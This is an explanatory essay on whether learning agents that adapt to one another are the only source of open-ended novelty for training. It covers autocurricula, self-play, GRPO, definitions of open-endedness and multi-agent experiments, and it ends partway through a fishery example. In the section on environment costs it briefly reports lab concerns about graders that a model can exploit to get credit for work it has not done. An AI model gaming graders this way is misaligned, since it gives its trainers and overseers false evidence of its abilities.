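# Are Other Learning Agents the Only Source of Open-Ended Novelty for Training?

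## The claim and the background it needs

Machine-learning systems improve by training on tasks they cannot yet do well, and a system that has mastered all its training tasks stops improving. Researchers in open-ended learning look for ways to provide an endless supply of tasks that are new to the learner but still learnable. Designers can write such tasks, programs can generate them, and a large enough world might already contain them. Another proposal is that learners supply them to one another, because a change in one learner's behaviour changes the tasks the others face. The strongest version of this proposal holds that only other learners can provide an endless supply.

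*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the proposal with a one-player game. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board with a full ring of 72 stones, which encloses the other 289 points. A learner can find this by trial and error, and after that there is nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones and the territory they enclose block Black's expansion. The game is then Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

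The argument depends on White learning too, so that Black's best reply keeps changing. Adding a White who never changed would make the game harder, but however strong that White was, Black could in principle find the best reply and then have nothing left to learn.

### Agents, policies and environments

Most work on this question uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The system is called the agent, and everything outside it that responds to its actions is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward over time. In solitaire Go, the agent is the player, an action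 is placing a stone, the observation is the board, and the reward could be the territory enclosed at the end.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, put these terms into mathematics. A history *h* is the record of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a function *e* that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each possible next observation. An agent is a function λ that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible action. With a measure of performance *v*(λ, *e*), such as average reward per step, the ordinary problem is to find the best agents in some available set Λ:

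Λ* = arg max *v*(λ, *e*), over all λ in Λ

Under this definition, a human opponent and a wall are both part of Black's environment. Because *e* may depend on the whole history, it can include a second player who studies Black's earlier games. Anyone who thinks other learners are special therefore has to explain what they add to *e* that nothing else could.

Learning in this ordinary problem comes to an end. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that masters Go and can then stop learning. They contrast this with continual learning, which they define by treating all learning as a search through a set of basic policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one of these policies after each new experience, and an agent is a continual learner if it never settles on one for good. A problem is continual if all the best agents for it are continual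 learners. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should learn continually, points out that changing the policy set or the learning rule can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. The paper criticizes the common practice of training a policy and then freezing it, which treats deployment as a series of problems that each have an end.

One paper uses Go as an example of a game that keeps learners busy, and the other uses it as an example of a game that an agent can finish. Both uses are fair. Leibo and colleagues call the space of strategies in Go "huge but still finite", so adding White enormously raises the limit on what Black can learn but doesn't remove it. The example therefore supports the claim that Black has far more to learn, but not the claim that there is no end to it.

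A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning, usually from easier to harder. Leibo and colleagues define it as a sequence of challenges, where a challenge is any change that alters how well the current policy does compared with other policies. Under that definition a curriculum needs no teacher, because when learners adapt to one another, each one's new strategy is a challenge to the rest. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence an autocurriculum. Engineers most often produce one through self-play, in which a system trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way, and so did AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

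### Why a mastered task gives no further signal

The loss of signal is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a common method for training language models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times and a checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each attempt *i*:

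*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r* + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and gets eight right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1 and each wrong one about −1. If all sixteen are right or all sixteen are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

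The signal fades gradually toward these extremes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's chance of success. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.22 at a 95% success rate and about 0.1 at 99%.

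Kim and colleagues also measured the effect. They ran a small reasoning model 128 times on each of 7,500 mathematics problems and picked out the 2,147 it had nearly mastered, getting them wrong between one and seven times. More training on those problems moved its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%, while training on an equal number of problems that it solved about half the time raised it to 44.0%. The nearly mastered problems raised it to 44.5% when the model started partway through one of its own rare wrong solutions and had to recover from the mistake.

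In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used another method to get more out of the same set of mathematics problems. For half of the attempts, the model chose with equal probability among its few most probable next words, which produced more varied solutions. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 26.6% after ordinary GRPO.

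So whether a learner can still improve on a fixed task depends partly on how it practises, and a plateau is weak evidence that no improvement is left. But the experiments do not show that a fixed set of problems stays useful forever. Kim and colleagues' gains levelled off until they collected fresh mistakes from the improved model, and their method could not use the 2,455 problems that the model never got wrong.

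Older forms of reinforcement learning also plateau. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents that find a good policy for an Atari video game and then learn no new strategies. Teams of agents learning to cooperate in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat scenarios, also get good at the scenarios and then stagnate. The StarCraft case is a problem for the proposal because each agent had other learners around it throughout.

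### The problem problem

When agents have mastered their tasks, an obvious remedy is to build new ones. Leibo and colleagues called the difficulty of doing this the "problem problem", meaning the engineering problem of producing large numbers of interesting environments for agents to adapt to. Researchers at the time were training agents in rich 3D simulations to get through mazes or forage over rough ground. Building each new world took labour comparable to designing a video game, and the agents could become only as clever as the worlds required.

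Spending has grown since then. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell environments to them. They call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. According to a press report they cite, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year.

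Quality limits the supply of tasks at least as much as money does. Interviewees worried most about graders that a model can exploit to get credit for work it has not done, and about supervising the growing number of people who write the tasks. Each task is also useful for only a short time. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time before they would train on a task, and one suggested dropping the task once the success rate reached about 70%.

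Programs can write tasks more cheaply, but adding more of these also seems to stop helping unless a program keeps adapting them to the agent. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software, using equal numbers of environments from different sources. As the number grew, the benefit levelled off for environments built by people and for those generated by a program, which stayed the same whatever the agent did. Over the range tested, the benefit kept rising for existing environments that another program had altered after analysing where the current agent failed. On a household task, for example, such an alteration might move a mug into a closed drawer so that the agent has to search for it.

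### From absorbing data to generating it

The proposal took a broader form once large language models had shown how much a system can learn from a fixed body of text. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2023; listed by Google DeepMind as *No agent is an island*), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing data to generating new data. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. They say that an algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the outcome, so somebody had to run the experiment.

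A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by trying actions and seeing the results. In a small, unchanging world, however, it settles into repeating the same actions in the same situations, and the data stop being new. Language models have a related problem, because a model trained naively on its own output tends to lose the rare cases. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose adding more agents to the world. Each agent's behaviour then changes what the others encounter, so even an agent that only does what already works for it will keep meeting unfamiliar situations. They hope this will lead to "compounding innovation", in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. Their main example is human culture, which also produced the text that language models train on.

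The article acknowledges that this is still far off. Existing multi-agent algorithms fail at compounding innovation, and each social mechanism the article borrows from biology has had only partial success on its own. The article also mentions other ways to keep an agent exploring, such as an environment that adapts to the agent or a curiosity reward for reaching novel states. It objects to engineered exploration because a designer still has to decide in which direction the agent should explore. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that such methods must eventually stop producing novelty.

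Others have doubted whether competition produces the right kind of novelty. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said self-play had interested him because it makes models using computing power without data. But he found its past forms too narrow, useful mainly for skills like negotiation, conflict and strategy. A stream of new tasks could continue indefinitely and still exercise only a few abilities.

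### The argument in three premises

Neither DeepMind paper sets the argument out as a deduction. In its strongest form it would go like this:

1. Learners that adapt to one another keep creating new tasks, without end.
2. Tasks made by designers or by programs run out.
3. A world that does not adapt to the learner is eventually mastered.

**Conclusion:** only other learners supply open-ended novelty.

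Premise 1 supports the claim that other learners supply endless novelty, while premises 2 and 3 support the claim that they are the only source by ruling out the alternatives. Either part can fail without the other. If learners that adapt to one another end up repeating the same strategies, premise 1 is false, and if premises 2 and 3 still hold, nothing supplies endless novelty. If a program could keep inventing learnable tasks, or if a world that does not adapt to the learner were too large to master, other learners might still be a source, but not the only one.

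The premises also need different amounts of evidence. Premise 1 only has to be true of some learners under some conditions, so one kind of interaction that never stopped producing novelty would be enough. Premises 2 and 3 cover every designer, every program and every world that does not adapt, so a single counterexample would refute either of them. All three premises are about the long run, but every actual training run ends.

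A program that learns to set tasks is hard to classify. If it counts as a learner, it doesn't refute premise 2, but the conclusion then covers many systems that few people would call another agent. If it counts only as a program, it may be a counterexample to premise 2.

Leibo and colleagues claimed much less than the conclusion. They explored the hypothesis that systems of many agents *sometimes* generate their own curriculum, and that its challenges grow more complex *under certain conditions*. They asked whether these autocurricula would produce enough diversity and answered "Perhaps not", because learners can keep learning and unlearning the same things, as players of rock-paper-scissors do. The first open question on their list is whether the challenges are diverse enough to solve the problem problem. They thought that humans had escaped these cycles through an exceptionally long cultural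 memory, but left open how to build anything similar in a computer.

Their case against designed tasks was also milder than premise 2. They wrote that building environments by hand is laborious and cannot scale indefinitely, but they accepted that more varied and complex environments would raise the limit on what a lone learner can achieve. Premise 3 is the closest to their text, because they did hold that an agent's environments limit how clever it can become. Their example was solitaire Go, though, and a 19-by-19 board with one simple best plan is not representative of every world that does not adapt.

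## What "open-ended novelty" and "another learning agent" mean

Researchers define "open-ended novelty" and "another learning agent" in different ways, and the choice of definitions can decide whether other learners are the only source of such novelty before anyone looks at the evidence. Under loose definitions, a program that counts upward forever produces open-ended novelty, and a line of code that picks the learner's next exercise is an agent.

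### Novelty for an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gave a definition of open-endedness that several later papers build on. Edward Hughes also co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced autocurricula.

In their definition, a system produces a sequence of things called artifacts: *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on. An artifact could be a training task, a scientific paper, or a game-playing policy saved at some point in training. An observer has seen the first *t* artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how far off the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

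- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

E stands for the average over anything random in the system. Novelty means that if the observer stops watching at *t*, there is always an artifact further in the future that is harder to predict. Learnability means that a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

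Suppose the loss is the number of steps ahead, ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 10 at artifact 20 and a loss of 20 at artifact 30. Predicting further ahead always raises the loss, so the sequence is novel. Once the observer has seen 15 artifacts, the loss at artifact 20 falls from 10 to 5, and each further artifact lowers it again, so the sequence is also learnable.

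Hughes and colleagues give an informal example of a student reading another research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still. Reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

### Cases that test the definition

A television showing random static looks different at every moment, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it. Hughes and colleagues explain that the observer can learn the distribution that the static comes from, and after that only chance remains. By their formula, the static is never novel, because every frame comes from the same distribution, so frame 30 is on average exactly as hard to predict as frame 20.

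In their second example, someone keeps switching the television to a random channel, and each channel has its own arbitrary distribution of images. A switch may bring something new, but the channels are unrelated, so watching for longer doesn't lower the loss and the sequence is not learnable.

A policy that has converged also fails the novelty condition. Suppose the artifacts are an agent's policies saved at each step, and the policy stops changing at step 1,000. Artifacts 1,000 and 5,000 are then the same policy, so an observer at step 10 finds them equally hard to predict. The sequence is not novel because its artifacts stop getting harder to predict after step 1,000.

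The definition also admits some sequences that seem to run out of novelty. One example is ℓ(*t*, *T*) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* = *T* − *t* is the number of steps ahead. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 0.99902 at artifact 20 and 0.999999 at artifact 30. Watching until artifact 15 lowers the loss at artifact 20 to 0.96875. Both conditions hold at every step, but for an observer who has seen only 10 artifacts, the loss at any artifact after number 20 is less than 0.001 higher than the loss at artifact 20.

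The definition cannot distinguish this loss from *T* − *t*, because both formulas put the artifacts in the same order of difficulty and the two conditions compare only which loss is larger, not by how much. Anyone who wants to exclude vanishing novelty has to add a minimum, such as requiring the loss to eventually exceed any limit. They must also defend the scale on which they measure the loss, since a score that runs from 0 to 1 could never meet that requirement.

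A more awkward case is accumulated noise, which the definition admits even though it excludes plain noise. Consider a running total of coin tosses, with heads adding one and tails subtracting one. For someone who has seen *t* tosses, the best forecast of the total after *T* tosses is the current total, and the average squared error of that forecast is *T* − *t*, the number of tosses still to come. The running total therefore meets both conditions, with exactly the same losses as the first worked example, although the observer never learns anything except the current total.

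Hughes and colleagues have a partial reply, because they say the choice of loss expresses what the observer finds interesting, and few people care about a total of coin tosses. But they also require the observer to fix the loss without any knowledge of the system, so the observer cannot pick a loss that excludes the coin after seeing it.

### Whose novelty counts

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find none of them new. A human engineering student finds them both new and learnable.

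In Go, an oracle that already knows the best possible strategy, and models how often AlphaZero's successive policies win against it, never finds any of them novel. An average human player finds the policies novel early in AlphaZero's training, but at some point they stop being learnable for that player, who can no longer work out how to use such unusual play. Hughes and colleagues suggest that observers who all reason well enough might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, but leave the question open.

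For training, the observer that matters most is the learner. Hughes and colleagues mostly judge their examples from a human point of view. They call AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, open-ended because its policies surprise expert players, who can then improve by studying them. But a program could keep surprising people for years after its own training had stalled, so the players' surprise doesn't show whether AlphaGo still has something to learn. The definition also allows a system to be its own observer, and Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo's self-play this way too, since the program plays against its own policy and learns from what it finds.

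If the observer is the learner, the two conditions roughly rule out the two kinds of problem that give GRPO no signal: problems the model always solves, which are no longer new, and problems it never solves, which are not learnable.

### How long is "without end"?

Every real observer watches for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if it meets both conditions up to time τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every τ. They put the horizon of AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of possible simulated tasks, at about one month of training. They expect POET, a method that evolves obstacle courses, to stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every possible course.

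The observer's memory can also set the limit. Someone reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order will keep meeting new and learnable material until they start forgetting earlier articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, and a longer reading history no longer helps.

If "without end" is meant literally, other learners cannot provide endless novelty on an ordinary computer. A closed computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so without outside randomness it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This is true even if the memory is filled with agents that learn from one another. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), a largely speculative paper, also concludes that connecting finitely many finite agents does not remove the limit on any one of them.

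On that reading, premise 1, that learners adapting to one another create new tasks without end, is false for any such machine, so the whole argument fails for an uninteresting reason. It is more useful to ask how the horizon grows as the learner gets more memory and computing power. The source has run out once doubling these resources no longer extends the horizon.

### Other definitions of open-endedness

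*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler test a year earlier. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time *t*, it will later produce something new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, so a game with a finite number of strategies qualifies only if the observer counts ever finer mixtures of those strategies as new.

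The definition doesn't require novelty to be learnable, so random static counts as open-ended for anyone who considers each frame new. Sigaud and colleagues give two trivial cases of their own. In one, an agent must count to *N*, and *N* keeps growing. In the other, it must reach a series of target speeds, each slightly higher than the last but never above the agent's top speed. They suggest that observers could require "substantially new" goals, or that the process should also keep producing new kinds of goals.

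The speed example has the same defect as the loss 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, because its steps also shrink towards zero. Under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, whether counting is open-ended depends on the observer. It is open-ended for an observer who always guesses that the last number will come again, whose loss is *T* − *t*. An observer who notices the rule predicts every number correctly, so counting is no longer novel to them.

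Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, worked on simulated evolution and took open-endedness to be the continual production of novelty. They then proposed four conditions that any evolving population must meet to achieve it:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal, non-trivial criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
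3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley illustrated the second condition with giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. They reasoned that no human designer could write a series of tasks rich enough to continue without limit, so "evolution itself is the only viable generator of such novel opportunities". This is close to premise 2, the claim that designed tasks run out, so adopting the four conditions as a definition would assume much of what the argument is supposed to prove. They offered the conditions as a hypothesis and tested the second one in a simulated world, where evolution stagnated when the creatures could not sense one another.

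Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection to the definition of Hughes and colleagues: an agent can keep producing new and learnable policies without getting any better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. In their notation θ is the unknown fact about the environment, *A* is the agent's action, and I(θ; *A*) is the information that the action carries about θ. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

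*B*(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing *A* that earn at least ρ on average.

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward (the information needed to earn that reward) in proportion to the time it spends. A choice among eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify any machine and no reward can require more information than that. Zhu and Van Roy also constructed a fixed environment that is open-ended and has no other agents in it.

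Their measure handles shrinking improvements better than the loss does. In one variant of their environment, the agent's chance of a reward can never exceed 1, so the gains must get smaller, but the information needed for each further gain keeps growing in step with time. The main drawback is that the definition covers only problems where each choice is independent of the others and the environment never changes, so it doesn't yet apply to an opponent that learns.

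*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) instead defines open-endedness as a capacity of the learner. A learner with a small set of basic operations and rules for combining them can generate an unlimited number of solutions, much as a speaker can form an unlimited number of sentences from a finite vocabulary. This could explain how a learner handles endless new tasks, but not where the tasks come from.

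Hughes and colleagues' definition is still the most convenient for comparing sources, because it applies to any sequence of tasks and any learner. *ROTATE* (2025) uses it for a method that trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it and places many current systems between static models and fully open-ended agents. Because of the coin tosses and the shrinking loss, the definition should also require that the novelty not fade to nothing and that the learner gain some ability from it.

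### Change, randomness and continual learning

A task can keep changing indefinitely without becoming new. In the rock-paper-scissors cycles that Leibo and colleagues warned about, every change of strategy is a challenge by their definition, but an observer who has seen the cycle repeat a few times can predict the rest.

Randomness is harder to separate from novelty, because what looks random depends on how much computing the observer can do. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator comes from a short program and a short secret key, but nobody without the key can predict it in a reasonable time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They consider every program *P* that can model some data *X* within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that minimises

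|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term, called epiplexity, is the length of the program in bits. It measures the structure that an observer with that much computing power can find. The second term is the unpredictable remainder. Static has a large remainder and almost no epiplexity. So does the total of coin tosses, because a very short program predicts it as well as anything can.

Finzi and colleagues also show why a short program can produce a great deal to learn. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with less does better to learn what types of objects emerge and how they move. AlphaZero likewise started from the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm, and became a large network that plays better than any person.

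This weakens one natural argument for premise 2, that a program can never teach a learner more than its programmer put in, but it doesn't refute the premise. Finzi and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data grow. However, their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, in which each doubling of the data adds about the same amount of epiplexity, and it doesn't construct an example.

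Continual learning is a property of the learner, not of what it learns from. Sigaud and colleagues object that a continual learner, as Abel and colleagues define it, could switch forever among the same few policies and never produce anything new. They add that if an environment keeps returning to the same configurations, the best agent might learn a solution for each one and then stop, unless it forgets. A robot with too little memory to hold both its summer and winter routines would have to relearn one of them every six months. It would never stop learning, but after the first year it would learn nothing new.

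The inference from open-ended novelty to endless learning is more secure. Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent facing an endless supply of truly new goals has to keep learning to do well. The exception would be an agent general enough to achieve any new goal at the first attempt, and the goals would then no longer be useful for training it. But evidence that a system never stops learning is not enough to show open-ended novelty, so studies that report only continued learning do not settle the argument about other learners.

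### What counts as another learning agent

Leibo and colleagues used a wider term than "learning agent": "adaptive unit", which covers a species evolving genetically, a reinforcement learning agent and a society whose culture evolves. Others use the word "agent" itself more broadly. The blog post *notes on aloe*, about a workshop on open-ended learning, discusses programs that make levels for the video game *Mario* and calls for "generator agents that never stop learning".

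The most common cases differ in whether the source learns, whether it has its own objective, and whether it responds to the learner. A source responds if its tasks change as the learner's policy improves, so an opponent that answers each move by a fixed rule does not respond in this sense.

| Source | Learns | Has its own objective | Responds to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
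| Past copy of the learner | No, it stays as it was when saved | Yes, to win the game from its side | Not by itself, though the stock of copies grows as the learner improves |
| Scripted opponent | No | Only what its programmer wrote into the script | No |
| Trained environment generator | Yes | Yes, often to find tasks where the learner does badly but could do better | Yes |
| Random mutation with a filter | No, though it may keep a store of successful tasks | No, the filter applies a fixed test | Yes, if the test measures the learner's performance |
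| Frozen model writing tasks | No | Only what its instructions specify | Only if someone gives it the learner's results |
| Text corpus | No | No | No |
| Proof checker | No | No | No, it marks every proof by the same rules |

The rival and the trained environment generator have all three properties, though few people would call the generator another agent. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes it as a teacher that designs levels to maximise the student's regret, which is the gap between the student's score on a level and the best possible score. Excluding the generator because its objective depends on the student's failures would also mean excluding White in a game of Go, whose reward is Black's reward with the sign reversed. A better reason to exclude it is that White acts in the same world as Black and under the same rules, while the generator builds the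 student's world but does not act in it. Experiments would have to show whether that difference affects how long the novelty lasts.

Past copies are hard to classify for another reason. A single saved copy never changes, so it cannot supply new tasks for long. New tasks keep coming because the learner improves and the training program saves new copies of it. All the adaptation comes from the learner, so if training against these copies counts as learning from others, a system training alone has others to learn from whenever it keeps copies of itself.

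When a method combines mutation with a filter, the two have to be judged together. In another method Jiang describes, a program makes small edits to existing levels and keeps the edited levels on which the student's regret is high. The program makes its edits without taking the student into account, and the filter only applies a fixed test. But together they produce harder levels as the student improves, so to the student the procedure would look like a teacher.

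A proof checker marks answers but sets no tasks. A text corpus does not adapt to the learner, but people who learned from one another wrote it, so it's debatable whether training on it indirectly involves other agents.

### Three readings of the claim

Depending on which of these cases count, the claim that other learners are the only source of open-ended novelty has three readings.

On the strict reading, only separate agents with their own rewards can supply open-ended novelty. Past copies of the learner, mutation with a filter, and frozen models must all eventually stop producing novelty, and the claim is false if any of them doesn't. Trained generators are a borderline case even on this reading, because a generator's reward can be computed from the learner's results, just as White's reward in Go is the negative of Black's. It is then unclear whether the generator has a reward of its own.

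The broad reading requires only some process that adapts to the learner. It fits the broad term "adaptive unit" and allows generators, filters and stored past copies. A counterexample would be a source that never runs out of novelty even though it doesn't adapt to how the learner is doing, such as a fixed world too large to master. Zhu and Van Roy's environment is a candidate, if their definition of open-endedness is right.

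The practical reading is that other agents are the richest source of open-ended novelty found so far, though not the only one. This reading is the closest to Leibo and colleagues' cautious claim.

The broad reading risks being true by definition. Tasks lose their training signal as the learner masters them, so a source must supply different tasks over time to stay useful. The easiest way to do this is to respond to the learner's performance, and a single line of code can do that by dropping every problem the learner now solves more than 70% of the time. If responding to the learner is enough to make something an agent, that line of code is an agent, and so is nearly every other source that works. The claim would then be almost impossible to refute, and it would give an engineer no reason to add a second learner.

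A few possible counterexamples would remain. Somebody could write an endless list of ever harder problems in advance, or a fixed world could be large enough that the learner always finds something new in it. A defender of the claim could answer that the learner itself adapts in these cases, by choosing which problem to try or where to go next, and could count the part that chooses as another agent. But every learner that explores has such a part, so counting it as an agent would rule out any counterexample.

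The claim is testable only if people can decide whether a source is an "agent" before they know whether its novelty lasts. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, similarly treats lasting novelty as "not by itself a measure of agency". Researchers can test the strict reading because they can tell from a source's design whether it learns and what its reward is. They can test the practical reading by giving the same learner equal amounts of training with rivals, with generated tasks and in a fixed world, and comparing when it stops improving.

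## How learning agents create new tasks for one another

Premise 1, that learners adapting to one another create new tasks without end, depends on a feedback loop between them. Graepel (2020) writes in *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for each agent, the other learners pose "ever evolving tasks".

### The loop between two learners

Suppose A and B play the same game many times. Let *J*(π_A, π_B) be A's average reward when A uses policy π_A and B uses policy π_B. The loop then runs as follows:

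1. A learns a best response to B, meaning the π_A that makes *J*(π_A, π_B) as large as possible.
2. B's old policy now earns B less, because A has learned to exploit it.
3. B follows its own rewards to a new policy, π_B′.
4. A's policy was the best response to π_B but may do badly against π_B′, so A has to learn again.

In a hide-and-seek example with invented numbers, the seeker at first only chases. The hider stays out of sight 30% of the time by running and 90% of the time by building a fort, so it learns to build forts. The seeker, which now rarely sees the hider, learns to climb in with a ramp, and the fort's success rate drops to 20%. The hider then does better if it first takes the ramp away. The seeker's learning made building a fort alone a bad policy, even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

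Leibo and colleagues distinguish choosing a strategy, such as building a fort, from implementing it, which takes a long sequence of small movements to put the boxes in place. A single change in a rival's strategy can therefore leave a learner with a large practical problem. But the problem may not be new, because players can return to earlier strategies.

Normally a reinforcement learning agent has to choose between exploiting what already works and exploring actions that look worse, and random exploration rarely produces a long, useful sequence of actions. In the loop, an agent explores while doing whatever currently earns the most reward, because the other agents keep changing what that is. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The hider doesn't need curiosity to move ramps, because it has a reason to move them as soon as seekers start using them. It still has to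 find the right movements by chance, so the hide-and-seek and board-game systems described below add some randomness to their agents' choices.

### Why the opponent should be about as good as the learner

A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster loses every game. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the beginner gets no reward signal, for the same reason that a language model learns nothing under GRPO from a problem it always gets wrong.

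The Elo scale, which rates players of chess and Go, shows how quickly the signal disappears. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the learner's chance of winning is roughly

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Against an equal opponent, the learner's chance of winning, *p*, is 50%, and the signal is strongest. Against an opponent rated 800 points higher, *p* is about 1%, and against one rated 2,000 points higher, the learner would play about 100,000 games for each win. Self-play keeps the rating gap near zero at every level of skill.

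A designer could get the same early signal from a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength, but the learner would eventually beat the best of them. In self-play, the opponent gets stronger whenever the learner does. But the win rate no longer measures progress, because two copies win half their games against each other whether or not they are still learning.

### Crowding as a source of new tasks

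The loop can also work among many learners that never fight each other. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, built one in which success enlarges a population and so changes the task. Their agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. They live on "islands", which are separate copies of the same environment. At the start of each episode, a member of the species goes to island *i* with probability

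μ(*i*) = exp(*w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ).

Training raises the weight *w*ᵢ of islands where the species earns more reward, so more of its members start there next time. A strategy that works with few neighbours may fail in a crowd, and the species then has to find a better one. The total number of individuals stays constant to limit computation, so an island's population grows only when individuals move in from other islands.

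The researchers tested the method in a game called Clamity, in which each agent is a young clam that swims around a 36-by-60 grid and can settle at any time. Once settled, it cannot move again, but it grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food until the episode ends at step 250. Patches rich in nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start, so a lone clam that settles at step 11 instead of step 1 loses ten steps of feeding without reaching one. Because short delays like this only reduce its reward, it learns to settle at once. In a crowd, clams whose shells touch earn nothing, so they do better to swim apart before settling, and with enough clams, some reach the patches.

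The researchers then tested every agent alone. Agents trained mostly in crowds swam to the patches, while agents trained only alone never did, and those given an added curiosity reward for surprising observations did so only occasionally. Training with a fixed group size of 32 also worked, but apparently less reliably, and those agents later went back to settling at once.

This is good evidence that the presence of other agents can lead a learner to behaviour it would not find alone. But the patches were there from the beginning, and an agent that swims straight to one has found the best solution and has nothing left to learn. The other agents helped learners reach that solution but did not make a better one possible. A designer might have achieved the same effect by penalising clams that settle near the starting point.

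Learners can also create tasks for each other by cooperating. In the same paper's second game, animals eat two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth, and an animal gets more reward if it keeps eating the same kind. An animal that specialises in one kind clears space for the other, so its neighbours get more reward from specialising in that other kind. Four species with separate networks got more reward, in total and per individual, than a single species whose members shared a network.

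### Dilemmas inside a group

Leibo and colleagues call a challenge from a rival "exogenous" because it comes from outside the learner. They also describe "endogenous" challenges, which a group faces when its own members compete or fail to coordinate.

The main example is a shared resource such as a fishery. Suppose ten boats share one, and an extra tonne of fish earns a boat $1,000 but reduces the value of future catches by $2,000, a loss all ten share equally. A boat that takes the extra tonne gains $1,000 and bears only $200 of the loss. If all ten do this, each gains $1,000 but loses $2,000, and no boat can solve the problem by holding back alone.

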